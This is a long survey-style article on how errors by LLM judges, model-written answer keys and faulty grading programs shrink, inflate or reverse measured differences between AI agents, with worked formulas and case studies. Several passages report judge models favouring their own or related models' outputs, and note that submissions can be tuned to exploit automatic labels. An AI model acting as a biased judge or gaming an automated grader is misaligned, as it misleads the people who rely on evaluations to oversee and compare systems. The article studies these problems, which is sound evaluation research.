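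It also shows how differently people and models can label the same run. On the 104 runs that both models and both human groups labelled, the models agreed with each other 89% of the time and the human groups 86%. A model and a human group agreed only 76% to 82% of the time, with kappas between 0.19 and 0.32, compared with 0.59 between the human groups. These runs include every disputed case, so agreement would probably be higher on an ordinary sample.

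On average, the human groups overruled the benchmark more often than the models did. The two human groups judged 21 and 14 of the 104 recorded failures to be either successes the benchmark had wrongly rejected or broken tasks, compared with 14 for GPT-5.5 and 8 for Claude. Although GPT-5.5 and one human group both had a total of 14, they gave different verdicts on at least 19 runs.

The models had more trouble with the causes of failure than with the verdicts. They gave the same verdict on 139 of the 150 runs (kappa 0.71), but their kappa for causes was only 0.41. Of the 122 real failures, the final labels attribute 39% to poor checking or ignored feedback, 35% to poor planning and 14% to faulty execution, such as clicking on the wrong thing. The most common single cause was repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked the same button 27 times while the page kept showing no results.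 These totals merge the human and model labels, so they don't show which causes the models tended to miss.

The boundaries between causes are also hard to draw. Under the study's rules, repetition counts as poor planning if the agent can't find another approach, but as ignored feedback if it has a workable plan and fails to detect that nothing has happened. Two careful readers could easily disagree about which label applies, and a program could find the repeated clicks with less effort than either reader.

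When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots, 12 of GPT-5.5's verdicts and 13 of Claude's changed. GPT-5.5 identified 8 wrongly rejected successes, down from 14, and Claude identified 6, down from 10.

### Stronger judges in 2026

The AgentRewardBench judges are from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are out of date. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) tested much newer models on 292 runs from the same benchmark, 92 of which the experts had labelled as successes. The judges gave each run a probability of success, and runs at 50% or higher passed. The false-positive rate and J are again calculated from the published figures.

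| Judge | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | J | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 89.3% | 54.3% | 3% | 0.51 | 0.933 |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 81.1% | 65.2% | 7% | 0.58 | 0.918 |
| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 77.3% | 63.0% | 8.5% | 0.55 | 0.907 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 88.9% | 34.8% | 2% | 0.33 | 0.874 |

All four have precision well above 70%, a level no judge reached in 2025. But they miss far more successes, and their J is lower than that of most of the old judges. With Opus 5.5 as the judge, the measured success rate would have been 19% for agents that succeeded 32% of the time. An evaluator who replaced GPT-4o with Opus 5.5 would have gone from overstating success to understating it, as the official rules also do.

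These results don't show that judges have got worse. Subramanian's judges saw no screenshots, at most 400 characters of the agent's reasoning at each step, and a shortened outline of the final page. Nearly a third of the runs came from VisualWebArena, where the evidence is often in a picture. It is reasonable for a judge to withhold a pass when it can't check whether the agent chose the right picture, and Dong and colleagues' models also recognised fewer successes without screenshots. The sample also differs from the 2025 test set.

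The last column, AUROC, supports this more favourable reading. AUROC is the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen success a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure. Opus 5.5 scores 0.933, so it separates the two well, and much of its low recall comes from where the cut-off lies. Kev-4B, a small model built to output probabilities without reasoning, has a lower AUROC (0.887), but at the same 50% cut-off it recognises 88% of the successes and has a J of about 0.67. An evaluator could lower the cut-off for Opus 5.5, but would need some expert labels to know how far.

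Side effects were still difficult to detect. The four judges' F1 scores were between 27% and 34%, with only 19 cases to find, compared with 84% to 90% for repetition.

Judges that can see the screen have done better on other sets of runs. WebJudge is a three-stage judge that Xue and colleagues (2025) introduced with Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark for web agents. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026), experts double-checked its verdicts on an agent's attempts at 500 tasks and found 90.0% of them correct, but its F1 score was only 77.4%. If both figures cover all 500 runs, WebJudge made about 50 mistakes and correctly identified about 86 successes, so most of its correct verdicts were on failed runs. Experts may also disagree with a judge less often when they check its verdicts than when they label the runs from scratch. Li cites Online-Mind2Web as another case in which automatic scoring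 inflated results by different amounts for different agents.

In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) provide a larger test with separately collected human labels. Nine graduate students labelled 931 runs by phone agents, about half of them successful. Two to four students labelled each run and settled their disagreements by discussion. Before discussion, pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash with 48 screenshots and a simple prompt, matched the settled labels on 90.9% of runs. Settled labels are easier to match than a single student's labels, so the judge is probably about as good as a student rather than better.

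More screenshots did not always improve accuracy. At about the same cost, GPT-5-mini was right 91.2% of the time with 16 fairly clear screenshots and 86.6% with 192 very small ones. Accuracy also varied by model, ranging from 80.1% for Qwen2.5-VL to 90.6% for GPT-5-mini when they used one method borrowed from an existing benchmark. On the hardest runs, Wang and colleagues found that one model mostly rejected successes and another mostly accepted failures.

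They also checked which measure of a judge's quality predicts whether it ranks agents correctly. For 30 combinations of model and method, they compared the judge's success rates with the human ones across 24 pairings of an agent and a benchmark. Judges with a higher F1 score gave rankings closer to the human ranking (a correlation of 0.90). Precision, which Lù and colleagues put first, had a correlation of 0.00 with closeness to the human ranking. A judge can get high precision by passing only the most obvious successes, and its scores then depend on how obvious each agent's successes are.

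## When label error shrinks or reverses a difference between models

A judge can rank agents correctly despite making many mistakes if the mistakes affect all the agents equally, but even a few can put the agents in the wrong order if they affect some more than others.

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they compare groups of patients using imperfect diagnoses. They call an error non-differential if it is equally likely in every group, and differential if it isn't. According to the European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*, non-differential error usually makes a difference between groups look smaller than it is. Differential error can shrink, exaggerate or reverse the difference.

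### When the answer key is wrong

Suppose an answer key is wrong on 20% of its items. Model A answers 85% of items correctly, both where the key is right and where it is wrong. Model B also answers 85% correctly where the key is right, but only 35% where it is wrong. Where the key is wrong, a model gets credit only if it gives the same wrong answer as the key, which Model A does on 5% of those items and Model B on 60%.

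| | Right where the key is good | Right where the key is bad | Repeats the key's error | True accuracy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85% | 85% | 5% | 85% | 69% |
| Model B | 85% | 35% | 60% | 75% | 80% |

Each score is 0.8 times the first column plus 0.2 times the third. Model A is 10 points better than Model B but scores 11 points lower against the key. Model B scores 80%, the same as a perfect model, which would be marked wrong on every item where the key is wrong.

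A key with just as many errors can also do little harm. Suppose Model C is right on 75% of both the correctly labeled and the mislabeled items and, like Model A, repeats the key's error on 5% of the mislabeled ones. It scores 61%, so Model A's true lead of ten points shrinks to eight, and the two models are still ranked correctly. Audits of answer keys usually report the share of wrong labels, which is the same in both comparisons and so can't be used to tell them apart.

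Model B's score benefits because the model tends to fail on the same items as the key's author and, when it does, nearly always chooses the same wrong answer (60 times out of 65). Model A matches the key's error in a third of its failures on these items, the rate expected by chance with three wrong options. Model B's tendency to fail on the same items is enough on its own to reverse the order of the two models. If both models matched the key in 60% of their failures on mislabeled items, Model B would still lead, by 76% to 70%.

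### How often models share errors

That 60% is realistic. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Guessing uniformly among the three wrong options would give 33%, but that baseline is low because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. Two closely related Llama models agreed on 97% of their joint errors, slightly more than Model B and the key do in the example.

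Models from the same developer shared more errors than others in this data, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers. Kim and colleagues then used the answers of one strong model at a time as the answer key. Each key tended to inflate the scores of models weaker than its source model, especially those from the same developer, and to lower the scores of stronger ones, because a stronger model gets no credit for being right where the key is wrong. Model-generated keys are therefore likely to be least reliable for new models that are stronger than the source model, which are often the ones evaluators most want to measure.

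The extreme case is a model graded against an answer key it wrote itself. In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests of maths and language understanding, then compared each model's relative score on its own test with its relative score on one written by people. The models generally did better on their own tests. To find out why, the researchers varied the wording, the choice of questions and the labels separately. Labels contributed most, accounting for 67% of the combined effect in maths and 80% in language understanding. When a model supplied the labels for human-written maths questions, its own score rose by about 9% of the average model's score.

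In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judge models mark other models' free-text answers as right or wrong without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the same questions, Llama scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. The two formats may differ in difficulty, but probably not by enough to explain why the judge preferred the smaller model.

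Choosing a judge from another company is a sensible precaution, but it may be becoming less effective. Goel et al. and Kim et al. both found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

### Judges and their own outputs

A judge that ranks its own answers first may simply have written the best answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), which studies preferences for models from the same developer, discusses the difficulty of separating bias from quality. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) separated the two by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising physicians, and then each model ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written each one. For each answer, the researchers compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with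 the average rank given by the other seven.

All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). Telling the judges which model had written each answer slightly reduced the bias. In longer consultations with simulated patients, the bias was about half as large.

This comparison had no expert labels, so it can't establish whether authors or outsiders are right when they disagree. Shared errors could be a simple explanation for the disagreement, even if judges don't recognise their own writing. A model that has learned the wrong dose of a drug will write that dose in its answer and accept it when judging. In a panel of all eight judges, an author supplies one-eighth of the average rank, so a bias of 1.22 places would move its answer by about 0.15 places. If the only judge were one of the competing models, the same bias would move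 that model's answer by the full 1.22 places.

When one model both writes and grades the test, the bias can determine which model ranks first. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write texts in four less widely supported languages, such as Bemba and Aymara, and grade all three models' translations into English. Averaged over the four languages, each model ranked itself first, so at least two of these rankings were wrong. When an independent metric graded the translations, the models still had an advantage on texts they had written, but a smaller one. Xu and colleagues chose languages in which translation quality differs more, because all three models translate widely supported languages almost perfectly, which makes any bias hard to measure.

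Self-preference is less consistent when judges assess agents. In AgentRewardBench, the web-agent data set, Li found that a Claude judge passed Claude's failures 5.7 percentage points more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks. But a Llama judge passed Llama's failures 7.9 points less often. Only three of 14 such differences, including the Llama one, were distinguishable from zero. An agent run contains more than the model's prose, so a judge may have less opportunity to favour familiar writing.

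### When the judge is wrong

Judges make two kinds of error, so the effect on a comparison is easiest to see in a formula. Let p be an agent's true success rate, TPR the judge's true-positive rate and FPR its false-positive rate:

judged rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

Now compare an old version of an agent with a new one. First suppose that the judge's error rates are the same for both. Subtracting the old judged rate from the new one gives (TPR − FPR) × (p(new) − p(old)), which is J times the true difference. If the error rates do change, the new version's judged rate also moves by an amount d:

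judged difference = J(old) × true difference + d

d = (change in TPR) × p(new) + (change in FPR) × (1 − p(new))

The first term is the shrinkage from non-differential error, and d is the effect of differential error. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* describes the same shrinkage in clinical trials. If researchers are equally likely in both groups to misclassify whether a patient responded to treatment, the treatment looks less effective than it is.

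Suppose true success rises from 50% to 55% between two versions of an agent, and the judge has a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.2 for both. J, the difference between those rates, is 0.7, so the judged gain is 3.5 points instead of 5. The direction is right, but with independent samples an evaluator would need about twice as many runs to detect the gain as with correct labels, since 1/0.7² is about 2.

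If the judge's false-positive rate for the new version is 0.1, then d is −0.1 × 0.45, or −4.5 points, and the judged result is a loss of 1 point. The judge has become more accurate, because it catches more of the new version's failures, but the comparison now wrongly shows the new version as worse. If the false-positive rate had instead risen to 0.3, the judged gain would have been 8 points.

Label error can more easily reverse a small difference between models, because the first term shrinks with the true difference and d doesn't. The next table keeps the same fall in the false-positive rate, from 0.2 to 0.1, and changes only the size of the real improvement.

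| True success rate | True gain | J × true gain | d | Judged gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 52% | 2.0 | 1.4 | −4.8 | −3.4 |
| 50% to 55% | 5.0 | 3.5 | −4.5 | −1.0 |
| 50% to 60% | 10.0 | 7.0 | −4.0 | 3.0 |
| 50% to 70% | 20.0 | 14.0 | −3.0 | 11.0 |

With these error rates, any real gain below 6.25 points would appear as a loss in the judge's labels. Sampling more tasks would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong answer, because it reduces chance variation but does not change d. Dorner and colleagues proved in 2025 that model-dependent bias can reverse rankings, and also derived a limit on how many labels a judge can save.

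### Differential error without favouritism

A judge's errors can be differential even if it doesn't know which agent it is judging. This happens when some runs are harder to judge than others and the agents differ in how often they produce those runs. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives length as an example. It cites, but did not rerun, an earlier analysis of AgentRewardBench in which GPT-4o recognised 88% of successes among the shortest third of runs but only 36% among the longest. Two other judges showed similar falls. Longer runs also tend to involve different tasks, so length may not be the cause.

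Suppose two agents each succeed half the time. Short runs account for 80% of the first agent's successes and 40% of the second's, and long runs account for the rest. At GPT-4o's rates, the judge would recognise 78% of the first agent's successes and 57% of the second's. If it mislabelled the same share of each agent's failures, it would report a success rate ten points higher for the first agent.

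Li shows that a reversal can occur even if the judge treats two versions identically on every task. When both versions succeed or both fail, the judge's errors on that task cancel out on average, so the comparison depends on the tasks where only one version succeeds. Suppose that, out of 200 tasks, a new version solves 30 that the old one failed and fails 20 that the old one solved, a true gain of 10 tasks, or 5 percentage points. If J is 0.5 on the 30 gained tasks and 0.8 on the 20 lost ones, the judge's labels will on average show a gain of 15 tasks and a loss of 16, making the new version appear half a percentage point worse.

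Tasks that separate two agents may also be harder to judge than other tasks. In AgentRewardBench, Li found an average J of 0.55 on tasks that only one of the two agents had solved and 0.67 on the rest. The judges passed 22% of the failures in the first group and 13% in the second. An evaluator who measures J on all tasks may therefore underestimate how much the judge's errors shrink a difference between agents. However, some of the failures that the judges passed may be successes that the experts mislabelled.

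### Thirty-five coding agents

To see how much this matters in practice, Li took 35 public entries to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real issues in open-source software. All the entries used mini-SWE-agent, a simple program that lets a model work through a command line, but with different models and settings. Three judges read 250 of the issues, along with each agent's proposed code change (the patch), and decided whether the patch fixed the issue. Li used the results of the software's own tests as the reference labels. Before collecting the judges' verdicts, Li chose 20 pairs of successive model versions, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Li left a fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, out of the main analysis because it stopped responding before it had finished.

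| Judge | Failed patches passed (median agent) | Good patches rejected (median agent) | Pairs with detectable differential error | Decisions that differ from the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 9.6% | 12 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 13.1% | 9 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 22.2% | 11 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

The judges were good at recognising working patches but bad at rejecting broken ones, and their leniency varied widely between agents. GPT-5 mini, for example, passed 9.5% of one agent's broken patches and 90% of another's. Differential error was detectable in 32 of the 60 combinations of a judge and a version pair (53%), compared with about 1% in simulations where a judge's errors depended only on the task and on whether the patch worked.

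Despite this, the judges ranked the 35 agents fairly well. Kendall's tau between their rankings and the tests' was 0.71 to 0.79, so the judges put roughly 86% to 89% of pairs in the right order. Most of those pairs were easy to order, since the agents' success rates ran from 20% to 78%, but half of the 20 version pairs differed by less than five percentage points.

For each version pair, Li also compared the decision an evaluator would make from the judge's 95% interval with the decision from the tests' interval. The decisions differed in 11 of 60 cases. In three, only the tests' interval showed an improvement, and in the other eight, only the judge's did. In one of those eight, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was run with more reasoning and a newer version of mini-SWE-agent. Its success rate changed by −0.4 points based on the tests (95% interval −5.2 to 4.4), but rose by 9.6 points based on GPT-6 Sol's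 labels (3.2 to 16.0).

These eight decisions may still be right. In six of them, the new version also did better on the tests, though not by enough to rule out chance. No judge confidently preferred a version that the tests had shown to be worse. But none of the new versions was significantly worse than the old one, so these pairs could not show whether a judge would approve an update that made an agent worse. Li's simulated non-differential judge disagreed with the tests more often than the real judges did, in about a third of cases, because shrinkage hides real improvements. Most of the real judges' disagreements were instead claims of progress that the tests did not support.

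On average, the new versions fixed about 6 percentage points more issues than the old ones. In the formula, shrinkage alone would have cut that difference to about 2 points, but differential error added 6.8, so the judges reported a difference of nearly 9. Differential error favoured the new versions because the judges were more likely to pass a failed patch if it came from a stronger agent. On the same issues, they did so 21 to 26 points more often for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half. Across the agents, the correlation between success rate and the share of failed patches that the judges passed averaged 0.82. The judges also passed more of the stronger agents' working patches, but that increase was smaller, so J was lower for stronger agents.

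The results from AgentRewardBench and Li don't both fit the idea that strong agents fail by a narrow margin and that near misses fool judges. AgentRewardBench seemed to support this idea, because judges there passed more failures on tasks that other agents had solved. Li predicted the same for the coding agents but found the opposite. Judges were much less likely to pass a failed patch if many other agents had fixed the issue. Perhaps judges can easily spot a bad fix when the issue is one that many agents can fix.

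Li later repeated the analysis with eight entries that used OpenHands, a different program for running coding agents. The correlation between success rate and leniency was 0.94, and J again fell as agents improved, so the pattern is not specific to mini-SWE-agent. But Li designed this follow-up after seeing the first results. It used the same 250 issues and judges, so it provides little evidence about other kinds of work. It also included no pairs of old and new versions, so it did not test the findings on release decisions.

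The tests themselves can also be wrong. If stronger agents more often write good patches that fail an overly specific test, the judges would be right to pass those patches. Li had GPT-5.5 review a sample with access to the maintainers' fix. It disputed the test result for 41 of 175 failed patches that most judges had passed (23%), but no more often for strong agents than for weak ones. This is some evidence that test errors do not explain the pattern, although GPT-5.5 may make the same mistakes as the judges. Li has prepared 489 patches for two human reviewers, who have not yet labelled any. The study also has a single author, its row-level data are not public, and GPT-6 Sol, one of the three judges, helped with the design, analysis and writing.

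### A nine-point gap reversed

Li found that a judge model's labels reversed the ranking of two agents on τ-bench, where agents handle customer-service requests and a program checks the final state of the database. On retail tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 71% of the time and GPT-4o 62%. Labels from three judges also favored Claude but exaggerated the gap. Labels from GPT-6 Sol put GPT-4o ahead by 17.8 points (95% interval 11.8 to 24.1).

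The nine-point gap was not especially small, but GPT-6 Sol judged these conversations very poorly. Its J on retail tasks was 0.11, so shrinkage alone would have cut the gap to about one point, and even a small differential error could then reverse the order. The actual differential error was large, as the judge was 23 points less likely over all the tasks to recognise a success by Claude than one by GPT-4o.

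The main reason seems to be a rule in the customer-service policy against calling a tool and writing to the customer in the same turn. All of Claude's conversations broke this rule, while most of GPT-4o's successful retail conversations did not. The program that checks the database does not test for this, but Li told the judges in the prompt that a successful agent must follow the policy. GPT-6 Sol rejected 350 of Claude's successes and cited the rule in about 111 of those rejections (32%). It rejected 236 of GPT-4o's successes and never cited the rule. Without the rejections that cited the rule, it would have rejected a slightly smaller share of Claude's successes than of GPT-4o's.

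GPT-6 Sol may therefore have applied its instructions more faithfully than the other judges, and a company that cares about the rule might prefer its verdicts. The error is to treat verdicts on full compliance as a measure of whether the customer's request was completed. One agent's harmless habit then makes the judge's error rate differ between agents. This is also why error rates measured on one agent can be a poor guide to another. In all three of Li's data sets, using such rates to correct the judge's scores made comparisons worse on average.

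### Close pairs in customer service

Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, studied a similar release decision at Amazon, using the successor to τ-bench. They ran 14 models from six developers, most at two temperature settings, for a total of 25 agents. A language model played the customer, a judge scored the conversation, and the reference was again mostly a check of the database.

The main judge, Claude Opus 4.8, ranked the 25 agents in nearly the same order as the reference, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94. But it ranked the worse agent higher in 31% of the pairs whose success rates differed by less than ten points (27 of 87), compared with under 1% of pairs with wider gaps (2 of 211). Bodhwani and colleagues found that this error rate was 45% for pairs less than five points apart, only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance.

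The 31% is uncertain (95% interval 12% to 50%), partly because many of the pairs share models. Some of the disagreements may also be errors in the reference ranking, which probably puts some close pairs in the wrong order because most agents' success rates have a standard error of three or four points. Bodhwani and colleagues reject this explanation in one appendix but attribute the disagreements to the reference's limited resolution in another. Either way, the judge was not reliable for choosing between similar agents. Such choices are common, since 55% of pairs in the top half of the ranking were less than ten points apart.

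Bodhwani and colleagues also found signs of bias towards a judge's own model family. On a seven-point scale, Opus 4.8's score minus GPT-5.5's was 0.75 points higher for Claude agents than for other agents. This comparison can't show which of the two judges was biased. Opus 4.8 still gave its three highest ranks to OpenAI agents, although the most successful agent was a version of Claude.

The choice of what to label mattered even more than the choice of judge. Three people rated 150 of the conversations without knowing whether the task had succeeded. They agreed closely about how satisfied a customer would be, and the judges largely agreed with them. But the agent had failed the customer's task in 23 of the 40 conversations they rated as satisfying (57.5%), almost exactly the failure rate in the whole sample (57.3%). One deliberately weakened agent stopped before completing any task, yet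 its satisfaction ratings were higher than those of several working versions. An evaluator could therefore find that a judge agrees very closely with these ratings and still not learn which agent completes the tasks.

A judge did better when it could see the tool calls and was told to consider whether the request had been resolved. Of the conversations it accepted, 20% had failed, compared with 40% of all the conversations in that part of the study.

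### Adding more judges

Evaluators often try to reduce error by taking a vote among several models. This works if the models make different mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. An answer key based on that vote would be wrong on about one item in six, mostly where many models share a mistake.

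Ameur and colleagues point out a different problem with judging each run several times with the same judge and taking the majority verdict, which is that the judge becomes more consistent even on runs it usually gets wrong. If a judge recognises one kind of success 40% of the time and another kind 80% of the time, a majority of three independent attempts would recognise the first 35% of the time and the second 90% of the time. If two agents differ in which kind of success they produce, voting would widen the gap between their true-positive rates.

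Combining different judges helped Li on τ-bench, where GPT-6 Sol's errors went in the opposite direction from the other judges'. Requiring three of the four judges to pass a conversation reduced the error in the retail comparison to half a point. On SWE-bench, where all the judges favoured stronger agents, a majority vote of three judges still had differential error in 11 of the 20 version pairs. In Bodhwani and colleagues' study, averaging four judges still gave 27 errors on 87 close pairs, the same as before.

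Bodhwani and colleagues also tried declining to rank agents when the difference between their judged scores could have been sampling noise. The share of errors among the close pairs they still ranked fell from 31% to 14.8%, but roughly half to two-thirds of the close pairs went unranked.

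## What happened to rankings when benchmark labels were replaced or corrected

The most direct way to test whether label errors matter is to keep the systems' outputs, change the labels and rank the systems again. Researchers have done this, or something close to it, for search engines, database agents, coding agents and customer-service agents. Only the search studies replaced human labels with a model's. In the other studies, people or programs made the original errors. Models may be more likely to share another model's mistakes than those made by people or programs.

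### Search results labelled by a model

The best case for replacing human labels comes from search. At TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), teams submit runs, the lists of documents their systems return for a set of topics. Trained assessors, such as retired intelligence analysts, label how relevant the documents are, and a program scores every run from those labels. *UMBRELA* (2024) introduced an open-source tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to label the documents instead.

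Upadhyay and colleagues tested UMBRELA at TREC 2024 in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024). They ranked the same runs with labels from the usual manual process, from UMBRELA, and from two processes that combined people and the model. UMBRELA's ranking correlated highly with the manual one on common measures of search quality, and they concluded that its labels can replace manual ones for comparing runs. The combined processes cost more than UMBRELA alone, but their rankings were no closer to the manual one.

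UMBRELA and the assessors still disagreed about individual documents. A run's score averages over many documents and topics, so those disagreements largely cancel out if they affect all runs alike.

Later studies mostly agree. *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?* (2025) found that DeepSeek-V3 did about as well as GPT-4o, while smaller models did worse. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) summarises earlier work on Portuguese collections, where model labels gave similar rankings on measures that reward putting relevant documents near the top. In one study, though, the rankings were not similar for precision and recall over the first ten results, so whether replacing the labels looks safe can depend on the measure.

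In *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024), Ian Soboroff of NIST objected to using LLMs to label documents by relevance because it is circular. A model that does this is doing the same job as a search system. Scoring other systems against its labels measures how closely they resemble it, and a system that judges relevance better than the model loses points wherever the two disagree. Kim and colleagues found the same effect with multiple-choice answer keys.

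Clarke and Dietz (2024) replied to Upadhyay and colleagues in *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment*. They point out that a high correlation over all runs can hide disagreement among the best runs, which researchers most want to compare. They also submitted a run designed to exploit automatic labels and showed that such a run can get an artificially high score. A correlation measured on systems that weren't tuned to the labeller is therefore weak evidence about systems that were.

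The argument for model labels is that human labels are flawed too. *UMBRELA* points out that assessors sometimes misunderstand what a searcher wants, and that a model may do better than an assessor who knows little about the subject. A model can also label documents that no assessor had time to read. These points are reasonable, but flaws in human labels also weaken the evidence for replacing them, because that evidence treats the ranking based on human labels as correct. GPT-4o's mistakes are also more likely than an assessor's to match those of a search system built on GPT-4o. The TREC results therefore support using model labels to compare a wide range of existing systems, but give much less support for using them to choose between the best few.

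### Human errors in a database benchmark

BIRD tests agents that turn questions in ordinary language into queries in SQL, the standard language for databases. A program runs the agent's query and a reference query and compares the results. People wrote the reference queries, and experts reviewed them. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) still found errors in 263 of the 498 questions (52.8%) in a widely used subset of BIRD.

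In one error, the question asks about enrolment in grades 1 to 12, but the reference query uses a column that includes kindergarten. Some Formula 1 queries wrongly leave out drivers who finished the race a lap or more behind the leader. Other queries count the same item twice. An agent running on OpenAI's o3 model looked for such errors by testing each query against the database. Two of the researchers independently checked all the problems it reported and upheld 83% of them.

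Jin and colleagues randomly sampled 100 questions from BIRD's development set and corrected 48 of them. They ran 16 open-source agents on the original and corrected versions. The agents' rankings changed by five places on average.

| Agent | Rank with original labels | Rank after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) |
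| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

A score of around 60% on 100 questions has a standard error of about five points, so some of this movement could be noise, but noise probably isn't the main cause. With the original labels, the ranking on these 100 questions had a Spearman correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on all 1,534, but only 0.32 with the ranking on the corrected version of the same 100.

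A more serious complication is that the researchers changed some of the questions the agents had to answer, as well as the labels. They fixed the reference query in 41 cases, reworded 19 questions, and corrected the background information in 17 cases. In six cases they added data to the database so that a wrong query could no longer give the right result by luck.

The agent SFT CodeS-15B fell from 56% to 52% after the corrections. On questions where only the reference query changed, it gained six correct answers and lost three, so better labels alone would have raised its score. Where the question or background information also changed, it gained three and lost ten. CHESS rose from 62% to 81%. Of the 26 questions it gained, 12 had a new reference query and no other change. On 11 of those 12, the query CHESS had written for the original question already matched the corrected reference.

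The original leaders may also have been fitted to the benchmark's mistakes. Contextual-SQL and OpenSearch-SQL each had 14 answers that went from right to wrong, the most of any agent, while the average was eight. Researchers test their agents on the development set while building them, so an agent that reproduces its mistakes has an advantage. The rewording could also account for some of these losses.

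The researchers revised each item for up to three rounds to reach agreement with the o3 agent, so the corrected labels may themselves be biased towards readings that a language model is likely to produce.

### Faults in grading programs

A grading program can produce wrong labels even if every reference answer is right. τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, compares the database at the end of a conversation with the one that the correct actions would have produced. The program creates the correct version by resetting the database and carrying out the reference actions, but it never restores the version that the agent left. This causes no errors in the benchmark's own software, which grades each conversation only once. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, used separate software that graded each conversation again after it ended, so the second grading compared the correct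 database with itself.

Chen corrected the labels by replaying the recorded actions from 4,320 conversations on a clean database, without running the agents again. The overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. The table's last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Agent | Success, faulty labels | Success, corrected labels | Share of real failures that had passed |
|---|---|---|---|
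| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | 94% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | 91% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | 70% |

DeepSeek fell from first place to third when the labels were corrected. Its original lead over Qwen3.7-Plus was 0.3 points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 1.4, so the faulty labels had not established that it was first. With the corrected labels, it trailed Qwen3.7-Plus by 8.8 points (2.0 to 15.6). Qwen3.7-Plus and Qwen3.8-Max are still too close to rank.

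Most of this is the shrinkage described earlier for non-differential error. The faulty program passed every real success and 83% of the failures, so its J was only 0.17. If it had passed 83% of each agent's failures, DeepSeek's 8.8-point deficit would have shrunk to about 1.5 points. Instead, it passed a slightly larger share of DeepSeek's failures than of Qwen3.7-Plus's, so the deficit became a tiny lead. An evaluator who saw four agents scoring between 86% and 98% might have thought the tasks had become too easy.

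The faults on HAL, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, were much more one-sided. HAL runs the same models in different scaffolds, the programs that connect a model to its tools. For τ-bench's airline tasks, it used Tool-Calling, a scaffold written for that benchmark, and Generalist, a scaffold meant for any benchmark. Across nine models, Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling on the 41 tasks that involve the database. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, traced the gap to the grader.

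The grading program runs only when a conversation formally ends, which usually requires the simulated customer to send a stop signal. The Generalist scaffold often sent a closing message and quit before that happened, and HAL recorded the ungraded conversation as a failure. The program graded 98% of the Tool-Calling scaffold's conversations but only 51% of Generalist's. When Liu graded the rest under the same rule, Generalist's success rate rose from 30% to 43% and the two scaffolds tied.

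Most of Generalist's gain came from tasks where the agent only needs to look something up. On these tasks, the benchmark accepts any conversation that leaves the database unchanged, so an agent can pass by doing nothing. On tasks that require a change to the database, Generalist's pass rate rose from 28% to 33%, and in every newly passed conversation the agent had made the required change itself.

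The correction reversed 48 of the 351 pairwise orders among 27 runs. Rankings within individual models changed less. Generalist trailed with eight of the nine models before the correction and still trailed with seven afterward, mostly by a few points on small samples.

Liu also found that HAL's records contain actions that the agents never took. When the grader carries out the reference actions, the software adds them to the agent's list of actions. This happened in 68% of 2,334 public records. In 58 of them, the agent had called no tools, but the record showed the complete correct solution. An expert or a model judge who labelled those records would have good reason to pass the runs.

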